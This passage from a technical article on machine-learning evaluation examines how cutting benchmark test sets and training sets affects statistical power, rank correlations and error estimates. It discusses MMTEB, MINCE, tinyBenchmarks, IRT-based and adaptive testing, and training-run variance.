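| 1,000 | 0.997 | 76% | 11% |

A test can therefore have a rank correlation of 0.99 but almost no power to detect a 1-point gap, which would take about 15,700 examples here. The correlation also depends heavily on which models are compared. Among only the five best of these 41 models, the same 100 examples give an expected rank correlation of 0.41, because the pairs that were easy to rank are gone.

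In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used the results of 470 models, with accuracies from 10% to 59% on MMLU-Pro, to measure how often a subset ordered two models as the full set did, for each size of accuracy gap. For models 2 points apart, subsets of 10 questions matched the full set's order at most 65% of the time, even with methods that choose informative questions. Subsets of 500 random questions matched it more than 90% of the time.

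Yauney and colleagues summarise each subset by its "minimum detectable ability difference", the smallest gap at which the two orders agree at least 80% of the time. This standard is much easier to meet than the minimum detectable effect. A gap of 0.84 standard errors is enough for 80% agreement, but 80% power requires 2.8 standard errors, so detecting the same gap with 80% power takes about 11 times as many examples.

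The 500-question result, 90% agreement at a 2-point gap, matches the formula's prediction for models that disagree on about 13% of questions. For such a pair, a significance test on the 500 questions would find the better model's lead significant only about 24% of the time. A 90% chance of picking the better model may be enough for someone who has to choose one, but a paper that claims an improvement needs stronger evidence.

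### What MMTEB cut

Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) used rank correlations to justify much larger cuts in *MMTEB*. The benchmark tests text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that a computer can compare their meanings. It expands an earlier benchmark, MTEB, whose English version could take two days to run on a single A100 graphics processor. The cuts vary by type of task, and some lose no information.

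Clustering tasks test how well a model's embeddings group documents by topic. The original version of these tasks required encoding many separate sets of documents. For most tasks, the new version encodes a 4% sample that preserves each topic's share, then draws ten overlapping sets from it. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared the two versions using 13 models and nine English tasks. The new version was 16 times as fast on average, and the rank correlation between the two versions averaged 0.96, with a range from 0.91 to 1.

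Many models can change rank while the correlation stays that high. In a list of 13 models, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on, six swaps in all, would still give a correlation of 0.967. When the researchers used a ranking that accounted for the uncertainty of the scores, the average correlation was 0.92 and the lowest was 0.74, for a set of Reddit posts.

On five of the nine tasks, the new version's scores also varied less. The scores aren't necessarily more precise, because the ten sets share documents. Lafargue and colleagues found the same problem with few-shot tasks that reuse images.

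In retrieval tasks, a model must find the documents relevant to a query. For each query, MMTEB keeps the 250 documents that a few existing search models ranked highest. It also draws 1,000 queries at random from datasets with more than that. Together these steps shrink the largest collections from over 5 million documents to at most 250,000.

In a retrieval benchmark, a model gets a score for each query, so removing queries reduces the number of examples and raises the standard error. Removing documents keeps that number the same but can make the search easier.

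The researchers tested the document cut on two datasets with seven models. On Natural Questions, which has one relevant document per query, the ranking of the models stayed the same even when only one irrelevant document was kept per query, although the scores became very high. On TREC-COVID, which has more than 500 relevant documents per query, the ranking became unstable at 100 documents per query, so they chose 250 to leave a margin. However, TREC-COVID has only 50 queries, so even the ranking on the full dataset is uncertain.

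MMTEB removed no examples from bitext mining, the task of matching sentences with their translations. The Flores dataset pairs the same English sentences with many languages, and the old benchmark encoded those sentences again for each language pair. MMTEB encodes each sentence once and stores the result, which reduces the number of English encodings from 410,000 to 1,012.

The researchers also encouraged contributors to shrink datasets before submitting them, while keeping each category's share the same. Many of the classification tasks have 2,048 examples, so the standard error is about 0.9 points for a model with 80% accuracy.

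After these changes, average scores on the English benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original averages. The paper's results tables cover 12 models, and swapping four pairs of neighbours in a ranking of 12 would give the same correlation. The averages also cover more than 50 tasks, which makes them much steadier than scores on single tasks. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that any particular shortened task still separates good models.

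MMTEB then removed whole tasks. It used linear regression to predict each model's score on one task from its scores on the others, and dropped the most predictable task. It repeated this until the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was below 0.9 for even the most predictable remaining task. It kept a task if dropping it would have eliminated a whole category or if the prediction error was too large. For the multilingual benchmark, it used a threshold of 0.8 and a manual review to reduce 343 tasks to 132.

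The English benchmark went from 56 tasks to 41, and its rank correlation with the original fell to 0.90. Some of this drop may be an improvement, because the smaller benchmark also excludes datasets that developers often train on, such as MS MARCO and Natural Questions, and several small English models that had trained on them did worse as a result. Rank correlation alone doesn't show whether a change in ranking is a correction like this or random error.

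The final English benchmark uses 2% of the original documents and takes 3.1 hours to evaluate a model with 7 billion parameters. The cuts account for only part of the time saved, because this run used an H100, which is faster than the A100 used for the two-day figure.

### Before and after in UniDial-EvalKit

*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing models in multi-turn conversations, reports individual scores before and after a cut. It reduced three datasets of between 4,053 and 5,276 dialogues to about 1,000 each, using stratified sampling to preserve the mix of dialogue types. (The main text lists a coding dataset, MemoryCode, in place of MathChat.) Five models ran on both versions, with these scores in percent:

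| Model | MathChat | Multi-IF | SafeDialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 77.4 → 77.3 | 68.9 → 68.6 | 61.3 → 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.9 → 77.8 | 64.2 → 65.1 | 54.0 → 54.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.6 → 70.5 | 31.8 → 31.8 | 46.9 → 48.8 |
| GLM-5 | 67.7 → 69.2 | 26.3 → 25.9 | 34.0 → 33.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.4 → 60.5 | 26.9 → 26.2 | 49.9 → 51.4 |

The average shift was 0.8 points. The largest were 1.9 points for MiniMax-M2.5 and about 1.7 points for Qwen3-Max, both on SafeDialBench. The paper calls these shifts minimal and infers that the datasets contain considerable redundancy.

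If each dialogue counts as right or wrong, the finite-population formula predicts a standard error of about 1.3 points for a random sample of 1,000 dialogues from 5,000, at accuracies between 50% and 70%. Sampling would therefore produce shifts of this size even if all 5,000 dialogues were completely different, so that inference doesn't follow.

The five models kept the same order on all three datasets, but most of their scores are far apart. The toolkit's main results cover nine models, and 10 of the 24 gaps between adjacently ranked models on these datasets are smaller than 1.9 points. On SafeDialBench, Gemma-4-31B leads Kimi-K2.5 by 0.3 points. If two models disagree on 20% of dialogues, the cut from 4,053 to 1,036 dialogues raises the smallest detectable gap from 2.0 to 3.9 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between adjacently ranked models.

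The published error bars don't reflect this loss. For the five models in the table, the 95% intervals centre on the scores from before the cut, so they apparently come from the full datasets. The scores in the main results are from after the cut, and 6 of the 15 lie outside their own intervals. GLM-5, for instance, scored 69.1% on MathChat, but its interval runs from 66.7% to 68.6%.

### How MINCE chooses a size

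Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, use simulation to decide how many examples to keep. They want to test many variants of a model on slow hardware, where a full evaluation can take tens of hours. Their method needs a few models' answers to every question in the full benchmark, and they use seven models. It works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random subsets of a given size.
2. For each subset, calculate every model's drift, the absolute difference between its subset score and its full score, and record the largest.
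3. Find the drift that 95% of the subsets stay below.
4. Increase the size by a fixed step and repeat, stopping when a step lowers this 95% figure by less than 1 point.
5. Draw one random subset of the chosen size and use it for all future models.

The drift in the table is the largest among the seven models on the final subset. The detectable gaps come from the sample-size formula with 20% disagreement.

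| Benchmark | Questions | Questions kept | Largest drift (points) | Detectable gap before (points) | Detectable gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 250 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 400 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1,500 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The median speed-up on graphics processors was 8.1 times for MMLU, 3.3 for GSM8K and 2.7 for IFEval.

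The drift on the final subsets was small partly by luck. On MMLU it averaged 0.44 points across the seven models, but it averaged 0.85 points when Das and colleagues tried 100 random subsets of the same size. Their simulations give 95% figures of 4.5 points for IFEval, 4.1 for GSM8K and 2.3 for MMLU. The finite-population formula gives the same three figures when we take 1.96 standard errors for the model whose accuracy is closest to 50%.

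Stratified sampling and sampling from clusters of similar questions did no better than simple random sampling. Stratifying helps only when average scores differ a lot between groups, so the gain is often small.

The stopping rule depends on step size. A bigger step brings a bigger improvement, so the search runs longer. The steps were 500 questions for MMLU and 100 for GSM8K. With steps of 100, the search on MMLU would probably have stopped at about 400 questions instead of 1,500, based on the formula. The rule also does not depend on how small a gap the user wants to detect.

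A small drift means that each model's subset score is close to its full score. Power depends on the gap between two models' scores, and if one drifts up by a point and the other down by a point, the gap changes by two. This is a serious problem when comparing variants of the same model, which are often less than a point apart.

The language model Hermes-4-70B and a compressed version of it scored 62.97% and 62.77% on all of MMLU-Pro. On the subset they scored 62.80% and 61.53%. Neither score changed by more than about 1.2 points, but the apparent loss from compression rose from 0.2 to 1.3 points.

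The correlation between the seven models' rankings on the full set and on the subset was 1 for IFEval and GSM8K and 0.96 for the other two benchmarks. With seven models, 0.96 means that one pair of neighbours swapped places. On MMLU, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.1 points ahead of Qwen2.5-3B on the full set and 1.5 points behind it on the subset.

One result is hard to explain by sampling. A heavily compressed version of Phi-4-mini scored 62.4% on the full IFEval and 54.2% on the subset. Das and colleagues attribute this difference to the combination of compression and instruction-following. But the standard error formula for a random subset applies whatever mistakes a model makes, and 8.2 points is more than 3.5 standard errors, so something else may have differed between the two runs.

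### Errors that models share

Some of the drift is harmless in a comparison. If a subset happens to contain easy questions, most models score higher on it and the gaps change less than the scores do. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) separates out this common shift and derives the models' errors on a subset from the covariance of their scores, which measures how far they succeed on the same questions. For two models with right-or-wrong scores, this leads back to the paired formula with the finite-population correction:

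standard error of the gap against the full set = √((d − Δ²)/m × (1 − m/N)).

*Bactrainus* tries to correct for the shared shift. For models that answered all 7,405 questions, it divides their average full score by their average score on the 700-question subset. It then multiplies each proprietary model's subset score by this ratio. This may bring the scores closer to their full-set values, but it can't improve the ranking of the proprietary models, because it multiplies all their scores by the same number.

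Correcting for a subset's difficulty can also make a score less accurate, since a subset that is hard for some models may be easy for others. On the GSM8K subset from *MINCE*, all seven original models scored below their full-set results, by 1.4 points on average. Three of the four models tested later scored above theirs. Hermes-4-70B, for example, got 67.8% on the subset and 65.4% on the full set. A correction based on the original seven would raise its subset score to about 69.6% and nearly double the error.

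### When a random cut does little harm

A random subset is useful for screening. A team with 20 candidate models and a test of 10,000 questions could give every model the same 200 random questions and drop those more than 10 points behind the leader. If two models disagree on 20% of questions, the standard error of the gap between them is about 3.2 points, so a model would fall that far behind an equally good rival in fewer than 1 in 1,000 draws. The risk is somewhat higher against the leader, because luck probably raised its score. If five models remain and take the full test, the team needs 54,000 answers instead of 200,000.

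During training, a few hundred examples will clearly show a climb in accuracy from 40% to 60%. They are too few to show which of two late versions is better if the versions are half a point apart. That takes about 15,700 examples, even if the two versions disagree on only 5% of them. Developers also need separate examples for the final test.

A random cut is also safe when the models' scores are far apart. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini-3.1-Pro by 33 points on SafeDialBench, and 100 dialogues would have been enough to show this lead.

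The sample has to be random across the whole test set. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) drew sets of 100 questions from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of mathematics problems generated from templates. When every question came from a different template, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score 99% of the time rather than 95%, partly because their formula omits the finite-population correction. When the questions came from ten templates, with ten questions from each, the intervals contained the target score only 54% of the time.

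All the models should answer the same subset, to keep the advantage of a paired comparison. But if the subset is permanent, a model that benefits from the choice of questions will benefit in every evaluation, so a close result needs checking on questions outside the subset.

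## Choosing which examples to keep

Evaluators may already know, for example, that nearly every earlier model got some of the examples right, or that two questions are almost the same. A subset chosen with this knowledge could match the full test set's score more closely than a random subset of the same size.

### Sampling within groups

The simplest method is stratified sampling, which draws separately from each subject so that easy subjects can't be over-represented. The variance of a right-or-wrong score, p(1 − p), is the sum of the variance between subjects and the average variance within them. If each subject keeps its share of the questions, only the variance within subjects contributes to sampling error.

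Suppose a benchmark is half history and half physics, and a model scores 90% on history and 50% on physics. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the total variance of its per-question scores is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each subject's accuracy is 20 points from the average, so the variance between subjects is 0.2² = 0.04. Stratifying the sample, with half the questions drawn from each subject, removes the between-subject variance from the accuracy estimate. This improves the estimate's precision about as much as adding 24% more questions to a simple random sample.

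Stratifying by subject usually helps much less when comparing two models, because it only removes variance caused by the gap between them differing across subjects. If one model leads by 10 points in history, the two tie in physics, and they disagree on 20% of questions, stratifying removes only about 1% of the variance in the estimated gap.

### Questions that stand in for others

Another approach groups questions by which models get them right. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted it from a 2023 method that used models' confidence in the right answer:

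1. For each question, list which earlier models answered it correctly.
2. Sort the questions into clusters with similar lists.
3. Keep the question closest to the centre of each cluster, called an anchor point.
4. Test the new model on the anchor points only, and weight each result by its cluster's share of the benchmark.

If three clusters contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the questions, and the new model gets the first and third anchors right, its estimated score is 70%. This works if a model that gets an anchor right also gets the rest of the cluster right. But some clusters group questions together only because the models used to form them happened to get the same questions right. When Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance, its estimates got worse.

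### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed for exams, replaces the long lists of results with a few numbers. In the two-parameter version, each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each model has an ability θ. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Discrimination determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. For a model with ability θ = 0.5 and a question with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 2, the exponent is −2 × 0.5 = −1, and P is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The table compares this model with a weaker one on three questions.

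| Question | Stronger model (θ = 0.5) | Weaker model (θ = −0.5) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, a = 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| b = 0, a = 0.5 | 56% | 44% | 12 |
| b = −3, a = 2 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.6 |

The first question separates the two models well. The second is equally difficult, but ability has little effect on whether a model answers it correctly. The third is too easy for both models. Software estimates the difficulties, discriminations and abilities together by fitting them to the results of earlier models.

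### How tinyBenchmarks estimates a full score

Maia Polo and colleagues described each model by several abilities instead of one, since a model can be good at mathematics and bad at law. They then clustered the questions by their IRT parameters and kept 100 per dataset as anchor points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in full.

A new model answers the 100 anchor questions, and the software estimates the model's abilities from the answers. For the other 13,942 questions, more than 99% of the total, it then predicts the model's probability of getting each one right. If the model gets 65 anchors right and the predicted probabilities add up to 8,700, the IRT estimate is (65 + 8,700)/14,042, or 62.4%.

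If the IRT model is wrong, so are those predictions. The final estimate therefore mixes in the weighted score on the anchor points:

estimate = λ × anchor score + (1 − λ) × IRT estimate, with λ = B²/(v + B²).

Here B is the typical bias of the IRT estimate, measured on earlier models, and v is the variance of the anchor score. By default, the software assumes that anchors have half the standard error of a random sample. If the variance of a single answer is 0.2, v is 0.2/(4 × 100) = 0.0005. A bias of 2 points then gives λ = 0.44. With that λ, an anchor score of 65% would raise the estimate from 62.4% to about 63.5%. With a bias of 4 points, λ would be 0.76.

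On MMLU, the estimates were off by about 2 points on average, and by no more than 4 for nearly all of the 99 test models. For a model with 60% accuracy, a random sample of 100 questions has an average error of about 3.9 points, and reducing that to 2 points takes about 380 questions.

The advantage is smaller when comparing two models. An average error of 2 points corresponds to a standard error of about 2.5. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 3.5 points, and the smallest detectable gap is about 10. If both models instead answer the same 100 random questions and disagree on 20% of them, the smallest detectable gap is 12.5 points.

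### Tests on similar and stronger models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full score on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. The methods could use every result from the "source" models, but at most 50 results from each new "target" model. In one experiment, a random 75% of the models were sources and the rest were targets. In the other, the sources were the weakest half of the models and the targets were the top 30%.

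The table gives the average error in points for eight of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 examples | Stronger models, 50 examples | Stronger models, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Weighted anchor points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
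| Anchor points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| IRT estimate | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, most of the methods beat a plain average over random examples, but careful selection contributed little to the improvement. A regression trained on the source models to predict the full score from results on 50 random examples beat both the plain average and tinyBenchmarks' estimate. Searching through 10,000 random subsets for the best one barely improved the regression.

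For stronger models, the regressions' estimates were very inaccurate, probably because they were pulled towards the lower scores the regressions had been trained on. Going from 50 to 200 examples hardly helped. tinyBenchmarks' estimate did much better, but it was no longer more accurate than a plain random average.

Maia Polo and colleagues had tested their method on newer models and found errors of about 2 points there too. But newer models aren't necessarily stronger than all the earlier ones, so their test was easier than that of Zhang and colleagues, which better matches the situation of a lab that has just built its best model yet.

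In Zhang and colleagues' results, regression on 50 examples had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the average score on 100 random examples. These results don't support their claim that a random average with twice as many examples beats every other method, even for similar models. The claim does hold for stronger models, where 100 random examples gave an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 gave 4.0.

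Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the random average in both experiments. It uses old results to correct the score from a random sample. For each new model, it learns to predict success on a question from the source models' results on that question. Suppose the new model gets 70% of its 50 sampled questions right, and the predictions average 66% on those questions and 62% on the rest of the benchmark. The sample was apparently about 4 points too easy, so the corrected score is about 66%. If the predictions are useless, the correction is small and the result is close to the random average.

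Even AIPW did better on models that resembled the source models. Zhang and colleagues measured resemblance by how much more often two models succeed and fail on the same examples than would happen by chance, given their accuracies. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 examples did better on average than random sampling with 100, but not for the models least like the source models.

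### Choosing by the text of the questions

A new benchmark has no earlier results to learn from, but evaluators can still compare the texts of its questions. To drop near-duplicates, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, turned each question into an embedding and linked every pair whose embeddings were close. They then looked for the largest set of questions with no links between them, called a maximum independent set.

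They tested this on 66 models and four benchmarks, including a 446-question version of GPQA. The chosen subsets of about 134 GPQA questions had an average rank correlation of 0.976 with the full ranking. Random samples of the same size reached 0.981, as did samples with equal numbers of physics, chemistry and biology questions. Stratified samples reached 0.982.

Kjorvezir and colleagues also compared their recommended version of the method with 1,000 random subsets of exactly the same size:

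| Benchmark | Questions kept | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random | Score error, chosen (points) | Score error, random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The chosen subsets rank models about as well as random subsets do, but their score estimates are clearly less accurate. Removing similar questions changes the mix of subjects. On GPQA, biology rose from 17% of the questions to 28%, and physics fell from 42% to 28%. This kind of change can shift many models' scores in the same direction while leaving their order mostly intact. On GPQA, though, the chosen subset kept only three of the top five models in the top five, while a typical random subset kept about four.

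Taking equal numbers from each subject had a similar but smaller effect, raising the score error on GPQA from 3.0 to 3.3 points. Evaluators could avoid this bias by weighting each subject's average by its share of the full benchmark.

The chosen subsets gave more repeatable rankings than random ones, but repeatability was measured differently for each. The runs for chosen subsets repeated a search on the same questions with the same links, while the runs for random subsets drew new samples. On GPQA, repeated runs scored 0.997 for chosen subsets and 0.971 for random ones, where 1 means identical rankings. A team that draws one random subset and publishes the list of questions can reuse it just as reliably.

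Similar wording was also a poor predictor of whether models would get the same result on two questions. Kjorvezir and colleagues paired each discarded GPQA question with the most similarly worded question they had kept. Models had the same result on both questions 58.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for pairs matched only in subject and difficulty.

Text was more useful for sampling from many benchmarks at once. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, chose between 70 and 200 questions from a pool of 61,498 in 35 benchmarks. They used a rule called facility location, which maximises

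f(A) = Σᵢ max_{j in A} wᵢⱼ,

where A is the set of questions kept and wᵢⱼ is the similarity between the embeddings of questions i and j. Each question in the pool counts according to its similarity to the nearest question kept. The algorithm repeatedly adds whichever question raises the total most. It needs no model results to do this, although Yao and colleagues did use results from 12 models to tune one setting.

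With 80 questions, the estimated scores for five broad skills, such as coding and mathematics, were off by 14% of the true score on average, compared with 21% for random selection. With 200 questions, the errors fell to 11% and 17%. Clustering by IRT parameters did no better than random selection at 200 questions, probably because 18 models are too few to estimate the parameters well. Keeping the hardest questions produced errors of almost 70%.

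Part of the advantage over random selection may come from spreading the questions across benchmarks. MMLU and MMLU-Pro make up at least 39% of the pool, so a random sample of 80 questions would include about 31 from those two and leave out many smaller benchmarks. A random sample stratified by benchmark would also avoid that problem.

### Keeping whole datasets

Evaluators can also keep a few datasets in full and drop the others, as MMTEB did when it dropped its most predictable tasks. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) described each dataset by features such as its size and chose a varied selection without using model results. For classifying time series, such as sensor readings, five of 112 datasets were enough for a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. Several of their methods also beat random selection on 57 language tasks derived from MTEB. On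 30 datasets for recommender systems, the gain over random selection was small and usually not significant.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) instead uses earlier models' scores. The method runs a new model on a few benchmarks and predicts the model's scores on the rest from the correlations between benchmarks. It chooses those few by applying facility location to the correlations, so that each benchmark is strongly correlated with at least one that is kept. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the missing scores that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

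| Collection | Benchmarks kept | R², chosen | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 5,452 models) | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| | 5 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| MTEB (56 tasks, 263 models) | 1 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| | 5 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| BenchPress (49 benchmarks, 83 models) | 1 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| | 5 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Choosing carefully helps most when only one or two benchmarks can be run. On MTEB, the advantage was no longer significant with five benchmarks. BenchPress gathers scores from papers and developers' reports, and two thirds of the scores are missing. This makes the correlations unreliable, and no method beat random selection on BenchPress.

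An R² of 0.92 leaves errors of about 28% of the spread between models. If models' scores on a subject have a standard deviation of 15 points, the predictions are typically off by about 4 points. That is accurate enough to tell strong models from weak ones but not to rank the top models. Smola also found that a selection made without a particular type of task predicted scores on that type no better than a random selection did, so evaluators can't rely on a selection to cover skills they left out when making it.

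### Error bars for a chosen subset

The usual standard error assumes random sampling, so it doesn't apply to a deliberately chosen subset. An estimate from 100 anchor points can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong for a particular model.

Significance tests have the same problem. If evaluators keep only high-discrimination questions, two models will look further apart than on the full test set. In the IRT example, the gap was 46 points on the high-discrimination question and 12 points on the low-discrimination one. McNemar's test on high-discrimination questions can help show which model has more ability, but it doesn't measure the accuracy gap on the benchmark.

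Researchers can measure the error by leaving some models out of the fitting and predicting their scores. The measured error applies only to new models that fail in the same pattern as the old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions but solve hard ones. They say changes in architecture or training data could cause this pattern.

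A more cautious approach is to choose the examples at random and use old results only to correct the score, as AIPW does. The sample is still random, so evaluators can calculate a standard error from the differences between predicted and actual results. The correction can reduce the variance by a fraction of up to about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results. To reduce the variance as much as doubling the number of examples would, ρ must be at least 0.71. The improvements that Zhang and colleagues measured with 50 examples correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.7 for similar models and 0.5 for stronger ones.

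No choice of examples can remove the full test set's sampling error, which is 2.3 points for a model that scores 60% on the 446 GPQA questions.

### Adaptive testing and refitting

Supporters of IRT propose to address the problem of stronger models by choosing the questions during the test. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to medical questions. The test starts with a random question and updates its estimate of the model's ability after every answer. It then picks the unused question that gives the most information about a model of that ability.

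In the two-parameter model, a question's information is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the model being tested has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, a question gives 0.25 if the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and about 0.05 if it is 95%. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 requires a total of 25, which takes 100 questions of the first kind or more than 500 of the second. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) stops the test when the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, so the test can be short for some models and long for others.

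An adaptive test gives a strong model hard questions instead of a fixed set designed around weaker models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that a fixed subset gives every model the same questions, but some models will get questions that reveal little about them. In an adaptive test, two models may answer mostly different questions, which loses much of the benefit of a paired comparison.

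The share of correct answers also loses its usual meaning, because each model gets questions it has about an even chance of answering correctly. Strong and weak models can therefore both score near 50%. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) makes the general point that the pass rate on such questions need not match the pass rate on the full benchmark. Evaluators have to convert the estimated ability into a score, which again relies on difficulties estimated from older models. An adaptive test can adjust to a model that is stronger than its predecessors, but its standard error is still too small if the questions that are hard for the new model differ from those that were hard for older ones. The test also needs sufficiently difficult questions, and a saturated benchmark has few.

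The other option, which Maia Polo and colleagues recommend, is to update both the chosen questions and the IRT parameters from time to time with results from newer models. This requires running those models on the full benchmark, which the subset was meant to avoid, but it can still reduce the total work if the updated subset is used for many evaluations. A team that runs five new models on all 14,042 MMLU questions, and 200 others on 100 questions each, needs about 90,000 answers, compared with 2.9 million if all 205 models answered every question. This suits a developer who tests hundreds of similar versions of one model, but it saves nothing for a lab that has a single new model to test.

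## What changes when the training set is cut

Cutting a training set changes the models themselves, so the true gap between them can shrink, grow or change sign. Extra test examples make the estimate of this new gap more precise, but they can't recover the gap between models trained on the full set. Cutting a test set is a smaller problem because it only makes the measurement noisier.

### Learning curves that cross

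A learning curve shows how a method's error falls as its training set grows. Suppose that with m training examples, two methods have these error rates:

method A: 0.08 + 3/√m

method B: 0.12 + 1.5/√m

With unlimited data, A's error would fall to 8% and B's to 12%. But A needs more data to get close to its limit.

| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.0% | 27.0% | B by 11.0 points |
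| 1,024 | 17.4% | 16.7% | B by 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 11.0% | 13.5% | A by 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 8.9% | 12.5% | A by 3.5 |

A's lead is 0.04 − 1.5/√m, so the curves cross at about 1,400 training examples. B would rank first on a benchmark with 1,024 training examples per task, the number that ScandEval uses for Scandinavian languages. If the models disagree on 14% of test examples, a test set of about 23,000 has 80% power to confirm B's lead at that training size. A team with 100,000 training examples that relied on this result would choose the method that is 3.5 points worse with that much data.

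Training both methods at two sizes gives some warning that their ranking may change with more data. B leads by 5.4 points with 256 examples but by only 0.7 with 1,024. If both methods' scores approach their final values at a rate of 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples, quadrupling the data halves the distance to the final gap. A would then finish ahead by 5.4 − 2 × 0.7, or 4.0 points. This estimate has about 2.2 times the standard error of a single measured gap, and real curves may have other shapes, but B's lead is shrinking so fast that it is unlikely to last.

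The ranking of methods can change with the size of the training set. *The Right Model for the Job* (Forster, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods for attaching labels to legal documents. With 200 possible labels and 2,000 or fewer training documents, two relatives of BERT, DistilRoBERTa and LegalBERT, learned nothing useful. They attached most of the labels to almost every document, and their F1 scores were close to zero. Simpler methods that compare the words in documents did much better. With enough training documents, DistilRoBERTa and LegalBERT had the best micro-F1, a version of F1 that pools the decisions on all labels. Cutting this training set to 2,000 documents would therefore have moved the two strongest methods to the bottom of the ranking. Forster and colleagues used default settings, so tuning might have changed the training set size at which the ranking reversed.

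### Variation between training runs

Using the same training method twice on the same examples gives two slightly different models. Much of the research here involves fine-tuning, or training an existing language model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning usually starts with random values in a new output layer and goes through the examples in random order.

Let s be the standard deviation of a method's accuracy between runs. If researchers train each of two methods R times and average the results, each average has a variance of s²/R. Adding the error from the test examples gives

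variance of the measured gap ≈ 2s²/R + d/n,

where d is the disagreement rate and n the number of test examples. (This is slightly pessimistic for large R, because averaging over runs also removes some of the disagreement.) With s = 1 point and d = 10%, the standard errors in points are:

| Test examples | 1 run per method | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| 2,000 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
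| 10,000 | 1.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

With one run each, the standard error is at least √2 (about 1.4) points however large the test set is, so the minimum detectable effect is at least 4 points. A significance test on the two finished models doesn't account for variation between training runs. It can show that one trained model beats another, but the next pair of runs might reverse the result.

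In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) cut eight GLUE datasets to 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned the large version of BERT 20 times on each. The table shows how large s was for the four biggest datasets. The last two columns give 15.7 × s², the number of runs per method needed to detect a 1-point gap with 80% power and unlimited test examples.

| Task | s, three passes (points) | s, longer training | Runs needed, three passes | Runs needed, longer training |
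|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 35 | 4 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 2.0 | 0.9 | 63 | 13 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2.7 | 0.8 | 114 | 10 |
| MNLI (textual entailment) | 4.2 | 1.1 | 277 | 19 |

Longer training also raised the average score, from 52.2% to 67.5% on MNLI. Three passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 32 give only about 94 model updates. Cutting the training set while keeping the same number of passes therefore also shortens training, and the comparison may then measure which method performs best with few updates.

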